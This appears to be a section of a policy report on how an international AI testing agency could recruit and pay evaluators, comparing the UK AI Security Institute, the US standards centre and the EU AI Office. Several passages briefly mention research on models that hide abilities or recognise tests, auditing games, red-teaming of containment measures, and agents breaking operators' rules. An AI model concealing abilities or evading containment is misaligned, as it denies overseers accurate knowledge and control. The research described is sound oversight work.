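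If the institute employed a hundred people paid at the middle of level 5, their salaries and pension contributions would cost about £12.8 million a year, or 19% of its £66 million budget. Even if average pay were much higher, the institute would have a good deal left for computing, grants, outside experts and its other staff.

### Tests instead of formulas

Candidates for technical posts submit a CV and a short written statement. They then take one or two skills tests, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding exercise, and have two to four interviews, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. The institute adapts the process to the job and the candidate. Applicants for the red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses in their safeguards, can expect a research interview and a technical assessment, followed by a meeting with the institute's senior leaders.

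Civil service interviewers often expect candidates to answer in the STAR format, describing a situation, their task, their action and the result. The institute has dropped that requirement even for non-technical posts, where it still follows the other civil service rules, so applicants who have never worked in government don't have to learn the format first.

The AI Security Institute also hires people early in their careers. The red team advertisement is open to everyone from junior to principal researchers, and the desirable experience it lists is meant as examples rather than requirements. In the spring of 2026 the institute also offered a six-month research post at level 3 that it thought would suit a recent master's graduate. The same graduate would need five years' experience to apply for an inspector's job at the IAEA.

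The institute says it can hire people of almost any nationality for most technical posts and sponsor their visas, whereas its non-technical staff have to meet the civil service's nationality rules. This matters because many of the best candidates for a London job in this field are not British.

Security vetting, however, limits whom the institute can hire. All staff must pass basic checks, including one for criminal records. The next two levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, according to the institute's careers page, but the advertisement for the programme manager asks for five. The engineering posts in the chemical and biological team are open only to British nationals, and some of those engineers may need the highest level of vetting, which typically requires about ten years' residence. The institute can therefore recruit widely for research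 on how models behave, but has far fewer candidates for work involving the most dangerous information.

The institute can also take people on secondment or as consultants, with different benefits from those of direct employees. This lets it use specialists who would not apply for a permanent civil service job.

### What the teams do

The institute's best-known product is probably Inspect, an open-source program for testing AI models. An evaluator gives Inspect a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow in attempting them and a method of scoring the answers. The evaluator can then run the same test on several models, including new ones as they appear. Other institutes can use or modify the software for free, much as the weather services share Anemoi. An international agency could adopt it on its first day, but would still need engineers to build tests and secure the environments where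 they run.

Several specialised teams carry out the research:

| Team | Work |
|---|---|
| Misuse Red Team | Attacks models' safeguards, partly with automated methods, and reports the weaknesses to developers |
| Cyber and Autonomous Systems | Tests whether models can hack simulated networks, work independently and do AI research |
| Chem Bio | Assesses whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons |
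| Model Transparency | Studies whether models recognise tests or hide their abilities |
| Control Red Team | Looks for failures in the measures developers use to contain untrustworthy models |
| Human Influence | Runs experiments on how AI systems persuade and advise people |

A single evaluation can require many professions. The chemical and biological team has machine-learning researchers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists and people who have spent years on weapons policy. In 2026 it was also recruiting a separate group of engineers to maintain the software that all its projects use. If an agency hired only scientists, they would probably spend much of their time on such maintenance.

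The red team makes a similar but looser distinction between two kinds of job. Research scientists usually choose the questions, design the experiments and take responsibility for the conclusions. Research engineers build the systems that run those experiments at scale. The institute lets people move between the two, which is useful in a small team whose projects change quickly.

Some of this research tests the evaluators. The Model Transparency team has run "auditing games", in which some researchers give a model a reason to conceal an ability and others try to detect the concealment. As with the IAEA's reference materials, the organisers know the right answer.

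The institute also publishes a good deal of research. The Human Influence team's study of how AI models persuade people appeared in *Science*, and the cyber team has measured how far openly available models lag behind the best closed ones, which the institute now puts at four to seven months. Publishing makes the work easier for outsiders to check and gives researchers something to show a future employer. The institute's grants for outside research, worth more than £15 million, let it draw on academics who do not want to become civil servants.

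The institute's teams share their test findings with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and help some of them improve their own safety assessments. Developers can then fix weaknesses before release, but evaluators who help design a safeguard may find it harder to judge it impartially. An international agency could reduce this problem by having different people advise developers and carry out the final assessment.

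### Borrowed models and national supercomputers

The institute can test most unreleased models without a supercomputer, because the developer normally keeps the weights and runs the model on its own chips. The evaluators send the model tasks through an online interface and need only enough computing power to run the test environment and analyse the results, which is far less than running the model would require.

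The institute needs its own access to chips for other work. It has to run openly available models itself to examine their internal computations, and it needs GPUs to train or alter models for experiments such as the auditing games. It has priority access to Britain's AI Research Resource and to Britain's programme to build an even larger supercomputer. Isambard-AI in Bristol, one of the machines in the AI Research Resource, has more than 5,000 GPUs, about twenty times as many as ECMWF's computer.

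The institute values this national computing programme at more than £1.5 billion, but it shares the machines with other researchers, so the figure is a poor guide to how much computing the institute uses. Priority access is still valuable because the institute can use a large machine when a project needs one without paying for it all year. A host government could cheaply give an international agency the same priority, though other researchers would have to wait whenever the agency had urgent work.

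Britain has also accepted computing help from developers for AI work outside the institute. A new biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such credits make sense for a laboratory that uses AI to look for biological threats, but a testing agency should be warier of them because a developer could offer fewer after an unfavourable report.

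### Changes at the top

Many of the people who built the institute have left. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He left and in June 2026 announced Sequent Research with former members of the institute's alignment team. In October the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed him as a witness from an organisation called Resolution in the programme for its *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) inquiry. The institute names Yarin Gal as a former research director, and Chris Summerfield held the post after him.

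Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up her full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her new part-time role as vice-chair lets the institute keep some of her knowledge. Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in June, but by the end of November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were running the institute.

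Within about half a year, the institute got new directors and its chief technology officer stopped working there full-time, around the time its chief scientist left. This is a lot of change for a body of its size. It does not prove that ordinary researchers leave quickly, since Beaumont's appointment was temporary and senior people have unusual opportunities elsewhere. But even moderate turnover would require constant recruitment. If technical staff stayed for three years on average, a team of 100 would need about 33 recruits a year. The IAEA would need only slightly more to maintain 275 inspectors under a strict seven-year limit.

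Losing several people from one research team would hurt an agency more than losing the same number from different teams, because there might be nobody left who remembered which experiments failed and why. The agency could limit the damage by having at least two people work on every test and requiring them to record failed attempts as well as results.

MPs have recognised the risk. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), a parliamentary committee concluded that the institute's work had depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and that Britain must protect both. It said the country needed to "retain, resource and constantly refresh" its expertise at the frontier. Retaining people and refreshing expertise can conflict, as the IAEA's rotation of inspectors shows.

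### What Britain can do alone

The institute can get a warning to the head of government in a day. Its directors sent their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 29 November, warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The next day Burnham read parts of it to MPs and promised to publish it that afternoon, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors of an international agency might first have to agree the wording with a board of governments, including some from the countries where the developers are based.

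Being part of the state also helps the institute do secret work. Its cyber team collaborates with the National Cyber Security Centre, and Britain can clear staff to handle classified material. An international agency would have no intelligence service and would depend on what each member chose to share. Few members would give an agency with staff from rival states the same information they give their own officials. For tests involving biological weapons or serious software vulnerabilities, the agency might have to leave the most sensitive parts to national teams and check their methods rather than all of their data.

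London is another advantage. Google DeepMind has its headquarters there and other developers have offices, so their local researchers can join the institute without moving house or taking children out of school. CERN's human resources department sees such moves as one of its main obstacles. An international agency could choose a city with many AI researchers, but governments usually award headquarters for political reasons. The agency would at least have less trouble with visas, because a host country normally agrees to admit the staff of an international organisation.

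The restrictions on the institute's early access in 2026 showed that the British government's backing does not guarantee full early access to American models. An international agency might have more bargaining power if the United States were a member, but could otherwise be in much the same position.

### What an agency could copy

The technical allowance would be the most useful part of the institute's pay system to copy, and the agency's founders could write it into the pay rules from the start. At the top of the institute's level 4, the allowance roughly doubles base pay. A similar allowance would bring a new P-4's pay in Geneva to about $326,000 after tax, just below what an under-secretary-general earns there. An allowance that large would be hard to get through the UN's budget committee, but a smaller one might pass. Keeping it out of the pension calculation would make it cheaper, and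 states could review it every few years as the market for AI researchers changed.

The hiring methods cost even less. An international body could give applicants a practical test, judge junior candidates by their work instead of their years of service, and review applications as they arrive. Combining these methods with the nationality rules that most international organisations follow would be harder. The agency could set a minimum score on the practical test and apply its geographical targets only to candidates who pass.

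Britain may soon divide the institute's field of work among several bodies. The committee wants a separate regulator with power to delay or stop the release of a model, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The October Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents caused by AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Researchers who do not also decide penalties may find it easier to work with developers. An international agency could likewise have testers report their findings and officials in a different department decide how to respond.

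An agency could also start by borrowing staff from the institute. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Experienced British evaluators could write the agency's first tests and train its first recruits. But twenty evaluators would be up to a fifth of the institute's technical staff, and Britain would soon want them back.

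## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the EU AI Office

The United States and the European Union each have an official body responsible for testing frontier models. The American centre examines unreleased models from most of the leading developers, but it has about an eighth of the UK institute's budget and no legal power over the companies. The EU AI Office can demand access to a model. It also hires from 27 countries under civil service rules, which makes it the existing body most like an international agency.

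| | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commerce Department decision | Commission decision of 2024, with powers from the AI Act |
| Staff | Probably a few dozen on its own budget | More than 125 in 2025, many of them not technical |
| Budget | $10 million a year | Part of the European Commission's, plus about €9 million for outside testing help |
| Specialists' pay | Up to just under $200,000 | Roughly €50,000 to €110,000 on the main specialist contract, before allowances |
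| Compute | Mostly the developers' own for unreleased models | Possible use of European public supercomputers |
| Known tests | Unreleased American models; open Chinese ones | Joint exercises with other institutes |

### A testing centre inside a standards agency

The American centre opened under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Commerce Department relaunched it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and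 Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency whose expertise in measurement makes it a sensible home for a testing body. One recent NIST publication, for instance, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse their results. But NIST's AI standards are voluntary, and no law of its own protects the centre from another reorganisation. In June, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would make the centre permanent.

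According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and looks for hidden weaknesses in rival countries' systems. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An evaluator seconded from the centre to an international agency might therefore find the two employers' aims hard to reconcile.

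### Pay, money and borrowed staff

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, this budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing or contractors.

NIST groups federal pay grades into a few broad bands, which gives managers some freedom in setting a specialist's starting salary. The general cap on federal salaries still applies, at just under $200,000 in 2026. The UK institute's top salary is nearly the same, at £145,000 (about $193,000). The British institute is larger mainly because its government funds more staff. Both bodies pay less than the UN, where a new P-4 in Geneva has take-home pay equivalent to a pre-tax salary of about $250,000.

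Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the centre needed more money and that testing specialists could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", short periods of public service. The House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million, slightly more than the British institute gets. He withdrew an amendment to provide that much because he could not yet say exactly what the centre would need.

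The centre can do more with its budget by using other agencies' experts. Federal agencies can lend each other staff on temporary assignments called details, though the lending agency decides how long it can spare them. A separate law lets agencies borrow people from universities and non-profits. In 2024 the centre set up a taskforce on national security testing with specialists from several departments, including Defense and Energy. This domestic form of secondment suits subjects such as nuclear weapons, where the Energy Department's laboratories have knowledge that an AI institute could not reproduce.

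### What the centre tests and what it publishes

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI work with the centre, and its scientists examine their unreleased models, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. The agreements are voluntary, but the companies have reasons to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department, which oversees the centre. In June, during a dispute over Anthropic's models and the Pentagon, the department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected the company.

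Two of the centre's published assessments in 2026 cover Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Both developers released the weights, so the centre could test the models without asking for access, though it would have needed suitable chips to run them itself. In August NIST signed an agreement on AI work with the Energy Department's science office, which runs some of the world's largest supercomputers. The agreement could help with computing power, but it does not by itself show that the centre has time on those machines.

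In August Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely models performed, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The centre still publishes general advice. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October it issued ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing. One is confirming containment before an agent resumes work. The centre wrote the practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. This advice is useful to developers, but it does not let outsiders check the centre's judgment of any particular model.

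The NSA also does some of the most sensitive testing. In June Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA led the design and only had to consult NIST, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The NSA uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which are powerful enough to qualify (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The government finished the detailed framework by early August and kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI said it had submitted its Astra model for review, but neither the company nor the government has to publish the result.

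Other governments would struggle to rely on tests whose methods and results are secret. An international agency would need the American centre to share at least its methods, or it would have to repeat the tests itself.

### Two departures and an acting director

In April 2026 the centre hired Collin Burns as director, then removed him within days after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's science office, replaced him the same month and resigned in July. The Commerce Department did not explain his resignation. One official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

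Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has been acting director since then. The Senate had just confirmed him as director of NIST, and NIST (2026) announced his appointment on 6 July. In early November he was still doing both jobs. An experienced deputy could keep the tests running, but a part-time acting head is poorly placed to negotiate with developers or persuade good researchers that the centre has a future.

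Burns's removal would worry an international agency more than Fall's, because people who have worked for a developer are among the best candidates to test developers' models. If governments could veto candidates over which company they had worked for, the agency would lose much of its recruitment pool. The agency could instead bar recruits from assessing a former employer for two or three years and let them work on other companies' models. Giving the director a fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity, would protect the post from such disputes.

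### The autumn measures

On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and a voluntary accord in which AI companies agreed to work with independent auditors (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role would be left for government testing if developers hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a public body can test models that developers would rather not have tested, but the US centre needs the developer's permission unless the model's weights are public.

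On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). It reports to the president and his chief of staff, and its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). The personnel office could help the centre most, since it oversees federal hiring rules.

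The administration then planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

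Supporters hope the move will bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, while critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Both may be right, because control by the president's advisers makes test results more likely to reach him but also makes pressure to change those results more likely. By November neither the Force nor the accord had given the centre a larger budget or any power to compel developers.

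### The EU's power to demand a model

The European Commission set up its AI Office in January 2024 within its digital policy department. The office enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, an EU law passed that year. The Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

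Article 92 of the Act lets the office evaluate a model itself. If the office doubted a developer's claim that a new model could not help someone make a biological weapon, it would normally begin by requesting documents under Article 91, and it could hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. If the documents did not show whether the developer was complying, the office could start an evaluation after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It could also start one to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from its scientific panel.

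The Commission can then request access through an API, the online interface through which software sends tasks to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give its reasons and set a deadline. Article 92 doesn't mention weights, so a developer might dispute a demand to hand them over or to let evaluators examine the model's internal computations. Article 93 allows the Commission to require safeguards if an evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

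Requests for information became enforceable on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine the developers of general-purpose models. It can fine a developer that ignores a request, sends misleading answers or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk up to €600 million. The power applies whether or not a developer has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, so it covers Meta, which declined to sign in 2025.

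The Act mostly excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so Article 92 is a weaker basis for testing before release than the voluntary American agreements. However, a developer that expects an evaluation in Europe has some reason to cooperate early.

### Hiring under the Commission's rules

In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff. That is more than the number of technical staff the UK institute reported a year later, but the European total also includes lawyers, policy officials and people who manage research funding. AI safety was only one of the office's five original units.

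The office hires many of its specialists as contract agents in "function group IV", the Commission's category for graduates who do advisory or technical work. Base pay runs from about €4,300 to €9,000 a month. Recruits who move to Brussels from another country usually get another 16%, so a junior one would start on roughly €60,000 a year. Contract agents pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, so the salary is worth more than the gross figure suggests. Even so, the UK institute's most junior technical staff earn at least £65,000 (about €75,000) before British tax.

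These contracts can last no more than six years in total. To stay longer, a contract agent generally has to win a different kind of post, often through a slow, general competition that rewards knowledge of EU administration as well as technical skill. The Commission can also hire temporary agents, who are on the better pay scale of permanent officials. It can also take national experts on secondment, usually for up to four years, which brings in people from national institutes without a long competition.

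Contract agents at the AI Office normally have to be EU citizens, which excludes most of the American, British, Chinese and Indian researchers in the field. This is a heavy restriction for an office that mainly oversees American companies. The British institute can offer most of its technical jobs to people of almost any nationality.

### Buying tests and consulting scientists

The office fills some of the gaps with outside help. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, divided into six contracts. Five covered particular risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the sixth covered software for testing AI agents. Spread over three years, the money would come to about €3 million a year, around 4% of the UK institute's budget. Contractors can supply specialists whom the Commission would struggle to hire, though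 the office still needs staff who can judge their work.

The office has also gained experience by working with other institutes. In 2025 the Commission joined Singapore, Britain and other members of the international network of AI institutes in an exercise on testing AI agents, covering cybersecurity, fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The aim was more to improve the tests than to judge the models.

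The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission's rules allow up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms and keep their ordinary jobs. They advise the office on how to evaluate models and can send it a "qualified alert" if they suspect a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can appoint panel members to carry out an Article 92 evaluation.

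Panel members must be independent of AI developers. This protects their credibility but excludes the people who know the newest models best. Academics without access to unpublished results may spot a danger only after others have reported it. The panel is also a poor substitute for permanent testers. If sixty people each gave ten days a year, they would supply 600 working days, or about three full-time employees' work.

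### What the European case shows about recruitment

The AI Office is evidence that a multinational civil service can hire some AI specialists on fairly ordinary public-sector pay. It is much weaker evidence that such a service could assemble a full testing team, because many of the Office's staff do other work and it contracts out much of its testing. Low pay is only part of the difficulty. An engineer from outside the EU may be ineligible at any salary, and a good eligible candidate may dislike a contract that must end after six years.

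An international agency could easily avoid both restrictions if its founders created a separate job category for technical staff, open to all nationalities and with the possibility of a permanent contract. This would be easier for them than for the Commission because the agency would have no existing workforce asking for the same terms. The powers in Article 92 would also be worth copying, but the founders should hire the first evaluators before those powers take effect, because developers will soon notice if the people demanding access don't know what to ask for.

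## Why researchers accept public posts below market pay

The UK institute hired more than 100 technical staff without matching developers' pay. One explanation is that some people will accept less money for a job that is safer, more interesting or more useful, while employers have to pay extra to fill jobs without such advantages. Economists call the difference in pay a compensating differential, an idea that *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality* traces back at least to Adam Smith in 1776.

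A person gains by taking the lower-paid job if:

value of the job's other advantages > pay given up

A researcher with a $600,000 offer from a developer would give up about $261,000 a year by taking a P-5 post in Geneva, so they would have to value the post's other advantages at more than that. Most researchers may not, but an agency that needs a hundred evaluators can fill its posts as long as a hundred good ones do.

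### What scientists will give up to publish

Comparing different people's salaries is a poor way to measure a compensating differential, because the most able people often get both better pay and better conditions. Suppose an outstanding biologist has two offers, $120,000 from a company that keeps its research secret and $100,000 from one that would let her publish. A less accomplished biologist has similar offers of $80,000 and $70,000. If she takes the job with publishing and he takes the secret one, the right to publish will appear to raise pay by $20,000, even though she gave up $20,000 for it and he would have had to give up $10,000.

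For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern collected the job offers that postdoctoral biologists had received, including those they turned down, and compared offers made to the same person. Employers that let scientists publish offered roughly a fifth to a quarter less pay than those that did not. The gap remained when Stern left out university jobs, but it appeared only when he controlled for differences between the scientists.

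His sample was small, and the gap between a developer's offer and a UN salary can be much larger. Someone who turned down $1 million for a P-5 post in Geneva would take a pay cut of about two-thirds, so the right to publish could be only part of the attraction. Evidence from other occupations is mixed. A 1980 review found "some clear support for the theory but an uncomfortable number of exceptions", and Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, describes persistent doubts about the credibility of later estimates.

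Two later studies by Sauermann and Roach asked scientists directly what publishing was worth to them. *The Price of Silence* asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need to accept industrial research jobs that differed only in their opportunities to publish. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014) surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Almost no salary would persuade some of them to give up publishing, but over a third of those most likely to go into industry would do so for no extra pay. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers are weaker evidence than real choices.

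The doctoral candidates who rated their own ability highest, or who trained at leading universities, placed a higher monetary value on being able to publish. They also wanted higher pay than other candidates, even for jobs that allowed publishing. An agency could therefore attract strong researchers by letting them publish, but it should still expect to pay them more than weaker ones.

Sauermann and Roach suggest that scientists who publish mainly to improve their career prospects may later ask for more money or leave, while those who want to contribute to science may keep accepting lower pay. An agency would probably hire both kinds and should expect the first kind to stay only a few years.

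### What AI researchers look for in a job

In 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, a survey of people with AI doctorates. Between 64% and 70% of respondents considered each of four things extremely important in a job: opportunities for growth, professional culture, technical challenge and ownership of their research. They thought government jobs were worse than university or private-sector jobs on all four. Only 31% would consider working for a government, compared with 75% for a university and 68% for a large company.

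These figures suggest that the work itself, as well as the pay, puts researchers off government jobs. They predate the recent boom in developers' salaries, and someone willing to consider a government job might still refuse one. Even so, a third of the field would be a large enough pool for a small agency.

Pay matters a good deal to people starting out. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) reports a survey of 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. They ranked six considerations, including ethical concerns, and gave pay an average rank of 2.31, where 1 is the most important and 3.5 is the midpoint. Most of them were not AI researchers, but they resemble the people an agency might hire at junior grades.

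An international body may have an advantage over a national one in recruiting researchers. In another CSET survey, only a minority of American AI professionals trusted the US government and military to develop AI in the public interest. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 524 surveyed researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences had high trust in international organisations and little in national militaries. They were surveyed in 2019 and were asked whom they trusted, not whom they would work for.

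### What an agency could offer

A sense of purpose is the reason with the clearest recent examples. In August 2026 Josh Engels left the Google DeepMind team that works on the safety of artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can. He turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and joined METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to DNA India (2026), he had enjoyed his old job but left because he thought so much was at stake. *‘We need more time’* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that at METR he plans to study how training produces models with unintended aims and whether existing safeguards are good enough.

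Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR at about the same time. But METR can set its own salaries and is already well known in the field, so these moves do not show that either researcher would have accepted a UN pay grade or moved to Geneva. Not everyone who resigns over safety wants to test models, either. Bilal Chughtai, who also left Google DeepMind, said he would help more people work on reducing catastrophic risks, according to The Free Press Journal.

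Other researchers move between developers. Southern (2026), in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, reports that Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Google's Gemini models, and John Jumper of AlphaFold left Google within the same week in June. Companies also hire from universities. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) found that this flow was growing and that industry tended to hire the influential researchers.

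An international agency could offer a strong sense of purpose, since it would work for many countries. That sense of purpose would soon fade if staff spent their time on paperwork or if nobody acted on their findings. Enthusiasm may also depend on recent events. Engels and Benton both moved within weeks of the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face becoming public, and an agency recruiting after a quiet year might find fewer people willing to do the same.

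Independence from developers also mattered to Benton, who writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition makes every leading company invest too little in safety. He doubts that governments will find the will to restrain AI "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies", and wants to show that outside checks can work. An agency could protect its staff from developers with secure contracts and compulsory funding from its members. Protecting staff from those members would be harder, because they might want gentler findings about their own companies.

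Researchers also want freedom from worry about funding. In interviews for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), machine-learning researchers in both universities and companies named freedom and choice as their main reasons for working where they did, and those in companies particularly liked not having to raise funds. An agency would be less attractive in this respect if its members paid their contributions late, as some of the IAEA's do.

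Early access to unreleased models would appeal to researchers curious about what comes next. On its recruitment page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) promises recruits access to several developers' models before release. A developer's own researchers can usually examine its models sooner and more closely, but they seldom see a rival's before release. An agency could let one person compare them all if developers cooperated or the law required them to. The appeal would be much weaker if access came only a few days before release or only through a chat window.

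The freedom to publish may have become scarcer in industry since Stern's study. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) compared researchers who had a paper accepted at a leading AI conference with similar researchers who had one rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top company within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Those who moved then published less, which reduced public AI papers by about 1,000 a year.

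An agency could attract some of these people by letting them publish, but each good paper would also bring its author to developers' attention. Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle to publishing, but the agency could give developers and governments 60 days to object to specific passages and then publish the rest. For its most secret work, it could look for candidates who don't mind not publishing, and there seem to be plenty of them.

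Researchers want the authority to choose their own questions, and an agency could easily grant it, as the UK institute does when it offers recruits "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure". They may also want their results to change what happens to a model. An agency that could only advise would give them less influence than a developer's safety team, which can at least argue with the people who decide on a release. The founders could promise that the governing board would receive every test report unaltered and have to respond within a month. If governments negotiated the reports' wording first, people who had joined to influence decisions would probably leave.

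Short terms would suit people who want to do public work without giving up a career in industry. An agency could offer three-year contracts with a real chance of renewal, and former evaluators would have skills that developers need. The offer would be less attractive if it came with a long ban on joining developers, or if the job kept people away from current research, because AI changes a lot in three years.

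### Shares, waiting periods and slow offers

A researcher due $600,000 in shares each year for four years would forfeit $900,000 by leaving a developer after two and a half years. The agency could reduce this loss at no cost by letting recruits wait to start until they receive their next shares, even if that took several months.

People who have made several million dollars at a developer can most easily afford a public salary, but the shares they already own also give them the largest financial interest in the agency's findings. Many cannot sell quickly, because a private company generally controls when its employees may sell and to whom. Putting the shares in a blind trust, where an independent manager runs the investments, would not remove the conflict, because the evaluator would know what the trust held until the manager could sell the shares.

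An evaluator who held OpenAI shares could profit from a bad report on Anthropic, so keeping evaluators away from their former employer's models would not be enough. Until such recruits had sold their shares, the agency could keep them out of judgments on any developer and have them build testing software or secure its computers. American law lets federal officials postpone capital gains tax when ethics rules force them to sell assets, and the agency could ask its member states to give its recruits the same relief.

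A mandatory waiting period before evaluators join a developer could also put people off the job. A year's unpaid wait would cost someone with a $600,000 offer the equivalent of $200,000 for each year of a three-year term, slightly more than a new P-5 takes home in Geneva. Paying leavers during a six-month wait would be fairer and would cost about $98,000 per person at a new P-5's pay. Even if 33 people left for developers every year, the annual cost would be only $3.2 million.

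Relocation would put off some candidates whatever the agency paid. CSET found that American citizens with AI doctorates mentioned location, friends and family more often than their foreign colleagues did, and salary and immigration less often. A foreign researcher waiting for permanent residence in the United States might have to abandon the application to move to Europe. Small offices in London and the San Francisco area would help, though the agency would need secure premises in each.

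Slow hiring would be particularly damaging for an agency that relied on a sense of purpose to attract staff. Engels announced his departure from Google DeepMind three weeks after leaving, when he was already at METR. The IAEA would probably have taken at least six months to hire him, so an AI agency would benefit from keeping a list of approved candidates.

National quotas would make it harder to use such a list. Suppose 40 good candidates apply for 20 posts, and 24 of them come from two countries that may fill only six posts between them. The agency would have to hire 14 of the other 16, with little chance to choose the best. It could avoid this by applying targets across its whole staff, so that having fewer Americans in other jobs could offset a surplus among the evaluators.

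### Would they all think alike?

Critics might object that an agency relying on its mission to attract staff would mostly hire people who already think AI is extremely dangerous. Benton writes that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI more capable than people, and Engels thinks the chance of immense harm within five years is high enough to make this the world's most important problem. For most AI researchers, extinction is not the main worry. Evaluators as worried as Benton and Engels might read an ambiguous result as a sign of danger, or neglect ordinary harms such as fraud.

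METR already faces this kind of criticism. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), an opinion article on a conservative American site, criticises Anthropic for having METR investigate its security incidents. It cites METR's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and past ties between people at METR and Anthropic. The article does not identify an error in METR's tests. Still, an international agency would need the confidence of governments that disagree about the dangers of AI, so even unfair suspicions could harm it.

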